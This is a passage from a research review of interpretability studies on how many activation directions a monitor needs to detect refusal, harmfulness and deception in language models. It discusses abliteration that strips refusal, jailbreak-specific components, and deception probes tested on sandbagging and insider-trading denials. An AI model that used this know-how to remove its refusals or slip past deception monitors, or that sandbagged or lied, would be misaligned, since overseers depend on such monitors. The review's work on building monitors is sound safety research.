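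Two further studies show how much the answer depends on the type of refusal and the test. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, and of a real private person, which it should not give. The other two prompts were close variants that the model could properly answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they aligned most closely.

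A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals and their controls. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this gap. The gap could come from a difference in how the activations vary or from a threshold that carries over badly. Someone choosing k should therefore look at how well detectors perform across kinds of refusal, as well as the cosines between directions.

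In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measure how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which adding or removing a larger subspace brings little improvement. In two models, with three and eight billion parameters, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Several different directions worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones.

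Wang and colleagues got a different result for a model that refuses because its instructions tell it to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Subspaces of up to five dimensions did not reliably control this behaviour. This doesn't show that the behaviour needs six or more directions, because another method might find five better ones, and removing three or more from the smaller model had already begun to make its replies incoherent. The subspace for safety refusals also failed to cover these refusals. A monitor built on harmful requests may therefore miss them, though the study tested control and not detection.

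Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder*, reviews such findings while comparing methods for stripping refusal out of open models. Several of those methods remove more than one direction, and the developers of one method report better results than with a single direction. But Young points out that removing each direction also takes away some of the model's capacity. Young cites the near-identical steering effects in Joad and colleagues' work and the one-dimensional result of Wang and colleagues as evidence against the need to remove several. Young concludes that a representation can have many dimensions without anyone having to remove many of them. A monitor's designer can argue similarly that refusals can vary in many ways without the monitor having to read every variation.

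### Harmfulness

Harmful requests cover even more ground, from racial hatred to tax fraud, so we might expect them to need many directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm on Llama 3.1 8B. They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its effective rank, which is the smallest K for which

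(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

Here the σ's are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest, and τ is the share of the total squared length that the first K directions must account for. With τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in all but one layer.

The 11 idealised refusal directions above would have an effective rank of 10 by the same test. The difference may be due more to the training data than to harmfulness itself. The researchers trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten safe prompts, using the same safe prompts for all 55 probes. Anything peculiar to those ten safe prompts affects every probe and makes the 55 vectors more similar. The probes were 90% accurate on held-out data of the same sort, but only 65% accurate when the researchers combined them and tested them on maths problems and a different set of harmful requests. A designer who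 set k = 1 because of this result might therefore be relying on a quirk of the safe prompts.

Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations, trained new probes on what remained, and found that these were also accurate. They take this as a sign that each category occupies more than one direction. The result shows that the information is available in more than one place, but a monitor can often combine such sources into one score. If two independent signals each separate harmful from safe by two standard deviations, their sum, which is still a single direction, separates them by √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

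In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then fitted a linear map, Wx + b, from activations before fine-tuning to the corresponding activations afterwards. The top singular vectors of W − I are the directions that training changed most. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of W − I stayed at 1 through the first ten layers and rose to a peak around layer 20.

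The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it from a late layer eliminated the refusals learned in fine-tuning. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One reacted to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and it worked against the main refusal direction in later layers. Another reacted to prompts that set up an imaginary scene and contained an instruction to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing that component made the model vulnerable to this type of jailbreak again, but it still refused other types.

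Here the number of directions needed for control depends on the behaviour being controlled. A single late direction was enough to control refusal in general, but the model's response to a particular jailbreak also depended on smaller, earlier directions. A monitor could therefore read the late direction to predict refusal, but it would also need some of the smaller ones to recognise the type of attack. However, the rank of W − I cannot serve as k, because it leaves out whatever the model could already recognise before this training, possibly including much of its knowledge of harm.

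*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a single direction. Ermellino and colleagues find the layer where safe and unsafe prompts separate best along one line, then train a linear classifier there. With 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples per subject area, classifiers on a three-billion-parameter Llama model reached F1 scores of 0.99 in finance and 0.98 in law. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught, and its maximum is 1. The score was 0.87 for attempts to override a model's instructions and 0.74 for implicit hate speech. Ermellino and colleagues acknowledge that one direction may not be enough for subtle harm.

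Their evidence is about classification, which is what a monitor needs. But they train a new direction for every subject area and every language, so "single" means one per context, and the directions could differ between contexts. The result supports k = 1 for a monitor with a narrow job, but it doesn't show whether one direction would work for a general assistant that handles all these subjects.

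Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction plays a causal role in the model. They subtract a multiple α of the unit direction ŵ from the activations of unsafe prompts, give the changed activations back to the same classifier, and find that it soon labels them all safe. But the classifier's score after this change is

wᵀ(x − αŵ) + b = (wᵀx + b) − α‖w‖

which falls below zero for any large enough α, whether or not the model itself uses the direction. A random direction has little effect because in a space of many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to w. To show that the direction affects what the model does, the researchers would have had to let the model go on and write its reply, as Arditi and colleagues did.

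### Truthfulness and deception

Researchers have reported both a general truth direction and separate directions for different domains. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these directions.

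One study tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. It also introduced two datasets of unusual lies. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true statement counts as a lie.

Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four but mostly failed on the two unusual kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the lies that were literally true scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. Yet one linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone, so there was a direction that works across all domains, which the separate probes had missed.

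If the shifts for different domains are linearly independent, which is likely for a handful of domains in 8,192 dimensions, some direction always gives all of them the same positive score. The existence of a common direction is therefore not very surprising. For example, the shifts (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5) point in nearly opposite directions, but the vector (1, 4) has a dot product of 1 with both. Noise can make such a direction useless, however. If each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the score along (1, 4) has a standard deviation of about 4.1, which makes a shift of 1 hard to detect. The joint probe's accuracy is more informative, because it implies that noise along the probe's direction was small.

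To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weight vectors. The ordinary cosine did this only moderately well, explaining 56% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets. A version that takes account of the data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B is the probe from the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Since w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the full expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data. A probe transfers well if it ranks the test examples in nearly the same order as the test domain's own probe.

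The two measures can give opposite results. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look like opposites. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the correlation between their scores is 0.995, and they are practically identical as monitors. Such large differences in variance are plausible in real models. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions carried most of the variation.

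This makes the refusal cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 hard to interpret, because we can't tell from them how much the corresponding monitors' outputs would differ in use. Before adding a direction to a monitor, a designer could compute how strongly its scores correlate with those of the existing directions on realistic traffic. If the correlation is close to 1, the new direction adds almost nothing. But this measure can't be used to predict transfer to an unforeseen kind of deception, because finding w_B requires labelled examples of that kind.

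To look for both general and domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were each accurate across every domain. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on one domain at a time and found directions that worked there and were close to chance elsewhere. The results show that truth varies along many directions, even though one is enough to classify it in the domains tested. They don't measure how many dimensions truth has, because Ying and colleagues decided in advance how many directions to extract.

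Steering gave a different result again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered along the domain-specific directions and the general one, and measured how much more probability the model assigned to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions increased this difference slightly, while the general direction slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the model's output. In that case, a direction that is useless for steering could still be good for monitoring.

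For a truthfulness monitor, these results favour a single direction trained on as many kinds of falsehood as possible over a larger k trained on one kind. But the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie in its test, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may still get past even broadly trained detectors. Results for deception are also less consistent than this one model suggests, since Kumar found no significant linear subspace for it. Further training can also move the directions. Probes trained on definitions and on factual, logical and fictional truths detected agreeable lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version, so a direction that covers all of these before chat training may need refitting afterwards.

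## Do these directions track the decision itself?

A monitor that tells complying from refusing does not yet tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Refusing is right when a request is harmful, and complying is right when it is harmless. That makes four cases, and a direction might track either of two things in them: whether the request is harmful, or whether the model refuses it. With ideal scores for both, the cases would look like this:

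| Request | Model's action | Outcome | Harmfulness score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Correct refusal | High | High |
| Harmful | Complies | Unsafe | High | Low |
| Harmless | Refuses | Needless refusal | Low | High |
| Harmless | Complies | Ordinary help | Low | Low |

Neither score alone identifies the unsafe case. An alarm on high harmfulness also goes off whenever the model correctly refuses, and an alarm on low refusal would go off during nearly all ordinary use. Subtracting the refusal score from the harmfulness score does identify it. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the difference is 0, 1, −1 and 0 down the table, so only the unsafe case is above one half. A single direction could still be enough to measure this difference, provided that both scores come from the same activation.

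Most training sets would not lead to that direction, because they contrast harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The harmfulness and refusal scores are both higher in the first case, so a probe could separate the two cases by harmfulness, by refusal or by the sum of the two. The sum is 1 for both unsafe compliance and needless refusal, so a monitor that learned the sum could not tell these mistakes apart. Designers need examples of both mistakes, at least for testing.

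Even with such examples, the table doesn't show how good the reply was. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) makes this point about people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where knowing whether the model complied isn't enough to tell whether it responded well.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The two scores would be of little use unless models represented harmfulness and refusal separately, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text. The researchers had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without these tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

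At the end of the instruction and again at the end of the prompt, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the mistakes were closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. A monitor's designer can therefore change whether it tracks harmfulness or refusal by moving it a few tokens.

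Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. Later work mostly agrees that the two are distinct. *HARC* (2026) reports the same result in five model families, but only in certain layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak cosines in longer conversations, and finds that harmfulness stays easier to separate than refusal. In 11 models, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found a cosine of 0.087 between the direction for recognising unanswerable questions and the one for safety refusals. The models rarely refused these questions, even when they recognised the problem.

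Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so this effect alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the normal reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged.

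The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. A reader of the researchers' post objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusing. If so, the reply would stay "No" whether or not the model's assessment of the request had changed. In an example from their slides, adding the refusal direction to a question about making a bomb also produced "No", which was the wrong answer.

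Some jailbreaks lower the refusal score but leave the harmfulness score high, as in the unsafe case in the table. Zhao and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector that checks which cluster a request falls in at the end of the instruction. With the Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, it detects harmful requests, so it would also flag those the model goes on to refuse.

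Safety training seems to act mostly on refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all 18 pairs, the MLP steps wrote more of the refusal signal in response to harmful prompts after post-training. The median share written in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%, while recognition of harm improved less. The paper also found jailbreaks in which both the harmfulness and refusal signals were weak, so an attack may not produce a high harmfulness score.

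A direction labeled a refusal direction may not match the last column of the table. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed one from harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so it does influence refusal. But harmless requests that the model refused, which should have scored high on this direction, had scores that overlapped with those of harmless requests it answered. We'd expect this if the direction also captured a good deal of harmfulness, since the two sets of requests used to compute it differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

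Harmfulness directions can reflect how an instruction ends rather than whether it is harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed one at the instruction's last token, and the identity of that token explained the scores in 71 of 75 runs. Llorente-Saguer's full stops pose a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues' directions probably contain more than punctuation, because a direction that only encoded a final full stop should not change an answer about harm. Still, anyone monitoring this token should make sure that the harmful and harmless examples end in the same ways.

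### Does a direction that predicts a decision also drive it?

A probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property of interest, or that later layers may not use the information. Researchers test this by changing the activation and observing how the model behaves.

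Arditi and colleagues used two of the tests on refusal, removing a direction (ablation) and adding it. A large addition can create activations that never occur in normal use. A third test, patching, avoids this by copying a value from another input. If the activation for one input scores 2 along a direction v and the activation for another scores 5, the researcher adds 3v to the first and checks whether the model now behaves as it does on the second input. All three tests need controls, usually random directions of the same size and a check that the output still makes sense.

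Sometimes a single direction both predicts and controls a behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B formats data. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always wrapped it in extra formatting marks unless the prompt told it not to. One direction separated outputs with the marks from outputs without them, and adding it removed the marks on every test query, which none of 100 random directions did.

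The result was different for the same model's made-up answers. The researchers asked about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference of means between them led the model to make up more answers. The researchers built a second direction from the words that typically open a cautious or a confident answer. It also detected the invented things almost perfectly, and adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

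The two detecting directions had a cosine of 0.11 with each other. Many directions can detect the same thing in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so a low cosine between one of them and a steering direction is weak evidence that the model does not use the information that the detector picks up. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

This matters for the most extreme result of this kind, in which detecting and steering directions are almost perpendicular. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted to control which values a model emphasises when discussing climate questions. They trained probes on 1,255 questions to detect four values, including social justice and factual accuracy, with an average F1 of about 0.78. For steering, they used the average difference between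 activations under a value-specific persona prompt and under a neutral prompt. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosines between matching probe and steering directions were between 0.01 and 0.09. Two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

However, the probes learned whether a *question* involves a value, while the steering directions reflect whether the model is *answering* with that value in mind. These properties are different, so the directions might well differ even if the model used both. The paper calls the probe directions "causally inert", but its steering results don't support this. The researchers measured how often steering increased emphasis on the intended value, minus the average for the other values. In a three-billion-parameter model, the probe directions scored 5.8 percentage points and the persona directions 5.9. The persona directions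 scored clearly higher, at 14.0, only after a correction for the overlap between them.

### What the probe reads and what the model uses

A probe's direction can also be part cause and part by-product. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took one truth probe apart to see which parts mattered to the model. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether statements were true or false. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder then broke each activation into features from a dictionary of 16,384. If feature i is active with strength fᵢ and has direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

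wᵀh ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (wᵀdᵢ)

where h is the activation and w is the probe's direction.

The researchers ranked the features by the size of wᵀdᵢ, which is the weight the probe gives to a feature, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

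Next they removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so general damage does not explain the changes. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the shared features influence the answer but do not switch deception on or off.

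Two further results suggest that features in the probe beyond the 16 shared ones also mattered to the model. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, compared with 12% for the 16 shared features. Also, the first ranking used only a feature's weight, and a feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the probe's score if it is never active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the score instead, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. The features that contributed most to the probe's score therefore also affected the model's answers, at least in this model and at this layer, but large weights didn't reliably identify those features.

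Large weights can also come from chance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out why this happens in probes that predict a number by linear regression. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the component and the target (the number to be predicted), σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. If a component is unrelated to the target, c should be zero, but in a sample it is typically around σ/√n (for a target with a standard deviation of 1). Without a penalty, the weight is then around 1/(σ√n), which is largest for components that hardly vary.

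With 8,000 examples, an irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 would get a weight of about 1.1, and one with standard deviation 10 would get about 0.001. The first would dominate the probe's direction even though it barely varies. With λ = 10,000, the first component's weight drops to about 0.0001, while the second's stays at about 0.001.

Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The probes predicted a person's birth year from the activation at the last token of the name. They then patched one person's score along the probe's direction into another person's activation and checked whether the model's predicted decade shifted to match. The squared error was 13.7 for the probe without a penalty, the same as with no patch. It was 7.1 with the best penalty, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly on the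 results of patching.

A monitor's designer would have spotted this problem without any patching. On people left out of training, the error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while that of the penalised probe only went from 0.27 to 0.28. In a small transformer that the researchers also studied, though, the probe without a penalty was about ten times more accurate than the penalised one even on new sequences, and moving the activation along its direction still had almost no effect. Someone who wanted to steer that model should choose the penalised probe, but someone who only wanted to read it should choose the other. (The theory covers probes that predict a number, and most safety probes are classifiers.)

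### Causal probes

If a monitor should read only directions with a causal effect, this could be built into training. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, do so with what they call causal probes. For each activation they compute a matrix

G = JᵀFJ

J describes how small changes in the activation alter the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and F describes how changes in those scores alter the probabilities. For a unit direction v, vᵀGv measures how sensitive the output is to a small movement along v. The researchers average G over examples of a concept and over the next few tokens, and keep the top eigenvectors, which span the directions with the most influence. They then train a linear probe restricted to this subspace. They tried subspaces of 8 to 128 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,600 to 4,100 dimensions.

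The experiments covered 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models. With 128 dimensions, about 3% of the total, causal probes steered better than ordinary probes by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, so those dimensions contained most of the information needed for detection.

Restricting the probe to these directions raises its error rate from 6.2% to 9.6%, an increase of more than half. The restriction improves steering, but a monitor doesn't need that. The comparison was with unrestricted probes, not with other 128-dimensional subspaces. The top principal components might have kept just as much accuracy, in which case the causal selection would have added nothing to detection.

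### Should a monitor read only causal directions?

The best reason to insist on causal directions is that a direction that only correlates with the decision can stop doing so when the setting changes. For example, a probe that relies on full stops will fail when the punctuation changes. A direction that the model uses to decide should be more reliable to monitor, since the decision depends on it. Emneby and colleagues mention a similar idea in statistics, a method that predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather and penalises whatever part of the fit changes between days, because a weight that keeps changing can't be the underlying causal one.

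But causal directions may not be stable either. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase the probability of words related to a concept, and repeated this for the same concept in different contexts. These directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most models their cosines stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. A direction taken from one context was at most 40% as well aligned with the concept in another. Refusal may be more consistent, because Arditi and colleagues could suppress it across many requests with one direction. But a monitor on one causal direction can miss a change made through another, as the independent refusal directions showed.

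A monitor can detect unsafe decisions from a direction that is only a by-product of them, as a smoke alarm detects fire from smoke, provided the direction keeps accompanying the decision. Designers can test this directly. For example, Pan, Barron and colleagues regard the directions behind their value probes as inert, yet the probes lost only 0.04 in average F1 when the researchers moved from one question-and-answer website to another. This was a mild change of setting, since the questions on both websites were about climate.

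Discarding directions that lack a causal effect can also make a monitor worse at separating safe from unsafe actions. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the best probe used the second one only to cancel noise. If the model itself uses only the first, a monitor limited to causal directions would have an AUROC of 0.921 instead of 0.991.

The probe in this example detects the difference the model uses, although its weights, (1, −0.8), point in a different direction. Sadeghi and Becker use a result from brain imaging to show the connection. Multiplying the best probe's weights by the covariance matrix gives the direction in which the classes differ. Here the first entry is 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36 and the second is 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0. The result, (0.36, 0), lies along the first coordinate, the only one in which the safe and unsafe means differed. It therefore helps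 to do this multiplication before comparing a probe with a steering direction, since a low cosine between the raw vectors may reflect only correlated noise.

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best directions for detecting truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the difference of means. The detecting directions, or probes, also transferred better than the steering directions when Sadeghi and Becker moved both between three models, using linear maps they fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROCs near the maximum make the probes look somewhat better than they are,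 but on a scale that corrects for this, the probes still did better in 9 of the 12.

Causal tests are more useful for checking what a direction means than for deciding which directions to monitor. Zhao and colleagues needed a causal test to show that their harmfulness direction represented harm and was not just another way to cause refusals. A designer can then keep any other direction that improves detection, as long as it also does so on data from a different source.

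## Does reading fewer directions help a monitor work on new tasks?

A monitor that reads fewer directions can do better on a new task if the directions it drops carried cues that correlated with the decision only in the training data. But in that data, such cues can look more useful than the decision itself, so the designer needs another way to distinguish the cues from the decision.

### How a training cue becomes noise

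Suppose a monitor for deception reads two coordinates of the activation. The decision coordinate averages +1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones. The style coordinate measures how formal the text is. In the training data the deceptive responses happen to be the formal ones, so this coordinate averages +2 for them and −2 for the honest ones. Each coordinate has noise with variance 1, uncorrelated with the noise in the other.

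With noise like this, the best direction is the difference of means, (2, 4), which is the same direction as (1, 2). Along (1, 2) the average scores lie 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 apart, and the scores in each class have variance 1² + 2² = 5. The AUROC in training is therefore

Φ(10 / √(2 × 5)) = Φ(3.16) = 0.999

Now move the monitor to a task where all responses are equally formal. The style coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the gap shrinks to 2, but the noise stays as large as before:

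Φ(2 / √(2 × 5)) = Φ(0.63) = 0.736

A monitor that reads only the decision coordinate scores Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 on both tasks. It does worse than the full probe on the training task but much better on the new one.

Other shifts lower the full probe's AUROC more. If formal and informal responses both occur on the new task, equally often in each class, its AUROC is 0.63. If the honest responses are now the formal ones, it is 0.03, which means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

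A monitor that reads only one coordinate can still fail on new tasks. In training, the style coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.998, so a designer who kept whichever coordinate separated the examples better would keep style, and the monitor's AUROC would drop to 0.5 when all responses are equally formal. No calculation on the training data could have prevented this, because both coordinates separate the classes and nothing in the data identifies which one represents the decision. The designer needs other information, such as examples from the new task, a judgement about what each direction means, or extra training examples in which formality and deception don't go together.

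### The probe that later studies build on

Much of the research on transfer starts from a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The probe is a logistic regression on the full activations of Llama 3.3 70B, trained with the kind of instruction pair that Natarajan and colleagues later varied. One test used roleplayed scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie. These were very different from the factual statements used in training, so a good score meant that the probe transferred to a new kind of text.

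The probe ranked those responses well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the experiment and reported an AUROC of 0.963. A probe on the full activation can therefore work on an unfamiliar task without anyone choosing a subspace first.

The monitor's detection rate is less certain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the repeat caught 86.7%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, traced part of the problem to the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the monitor judges each response by its average score. Correcting this lowered detection on the roleplaying scenarios to 73.2%.

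### Searching for a subspace that transfers

Yoo and Skapars used the same family of datasets but trained on the roleplaying scenarios themselves, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response. Removing ambiguous cases left 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses for training, far fewer than the 4,096 entries in each activation.

They tested the probes on three other tasks. In two of them, the model plays a trader who has used inside information. One tests whether the trader's report admits this, and the other tests whether the trader denies it when asked directly, after already hiding it. The third is sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly at some questions. Probes on the full activation had AUROCs of 0.706 on the trading report, 0.874 on the direct denial and 0.606 on sandbagging.

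Yoo and Skapars trained probes on labelled examples from each target task, using only the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying data. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the roleplaying probe had learned a poor direction in a space that contained good ones.

Yoo and Skapars tested whether roleplaying examples could lead to a good direction by searching for a helpful subset of the 100 components. Starting with no components, they tried adding each one in turn, trained a probe on the roleplaying labels, and kept the component that raised AUROC on the target task the most. They repeated this until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of the target examples and scored the result on the remaining fifth, repeating the process so that each fifth was held out once. On average, they kept 15 components for the trading report,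 8 for the direct denial and 14 for sandbagging.

These are the AUROCs for the two harder tasks, including a method that uses no target labels:

| Target task | Full activation | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

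The search performs nearly as well as a probe trained on the target, although its weights are fit only on roleplaying examples. Roleplaying examples can therefore give a probe the right weights, provided someone first removes the components that would cause errors.

However, the search used labels from the target task to decide which components to remove. A defender who faces a new kind of deception has no such labels, so the search shows that a good subspace exists but not that a defender can find it. Anyone who has the labels could also train on them directly, which worked slightly better on both tasks.

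The search also found a different subspace for each task. When Yoo and Skapars ran it on each complete target dataset, it returned lists of 7 to 15 components. Five components appeared on two lists, and none appeared on all three. Random lists of the same lengths, drawn from 100 components, would share about four. A step-by-step search can pick either of two components that do a similar job, so the subspaces may have more in common than the lists suggest. Still, these results provide little evidence of one small subspace for deception in general.

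### Choosing components without target labels

Simple rules for choosing the components did not work. Choosing those with the largest variance worked as well as the search only on the direct denial, where the full activation already did well. Ranking components by their weight in the roleplaying probe, multiplied by how much each one varies, produced probes that transferred only about as well as the full activation. We would expect this from the two-coordinate example, because the training cue gets the largest weight.

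Another ranking failed more surprisingly. Yoo and Skapars ranked components by their weight in a probe trained on the target task, then retrained the probe on roleplaying using only the top components. This worked well for the trading report but was worse than the search on the direct denial and below chance on sandbagging. The reason may be that some components separate the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs. Suppose a component averages +1 for deceptive roleplaying responses and −1 for deceptive sandbagging responses. It will rank highly in a probe trained on sandbagging, but a probe trained on roleplaying will give it the wrong sign for sandbagging.

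Using a language model as a judge worked better. GPT-5 mini described each component from the eight roleplaying examples at either extreme and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was told to give low ratings to components that reflected surface cues or habits of wording. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs.

A probe on those 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full activation and the label-guided search on the trading report, and 25% of the gap on sandbagging. It also beat a probe on the 19 components with the highest variance on both tasks, and a probe on the 81 components the judge had not chosen. The gain on sandbagging has little practical use because an AUROC of 0.662 is still poor.

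The judge's descriptions suggest why this might work. One component that got a 6 separates denying or deflecting a question from giving specific details, a difference that could plausibly occur in many kinds of deception. The judge gave a 3 to a component that separates talk of medical leave from talk of project status. But the label-guided search had chosen that component for both the trading report and sandbagging, so either the judge missed something or the component helped for a reason that isn't visible in its extreme examples.

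Yoo and Skapars did not compare the judge's 19 components with random sets of 19. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to any 19 makes a probe less able to overfit 231 examples. The comparison with the top components by variance suggests this is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But those components may contain unusually many surface cues, and a random set might have done better than the top components did.

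### Coordinates taken from personas

Another approach is to find the subspace before looking at the dataset that will train the probe. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) did this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, using the method behind the Assistant Axis. They told Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, as well as its usual assistant role. In each role, the model answered ten questions about what to disclose, such as whether an account of a failed project should mention one's own mistakes.

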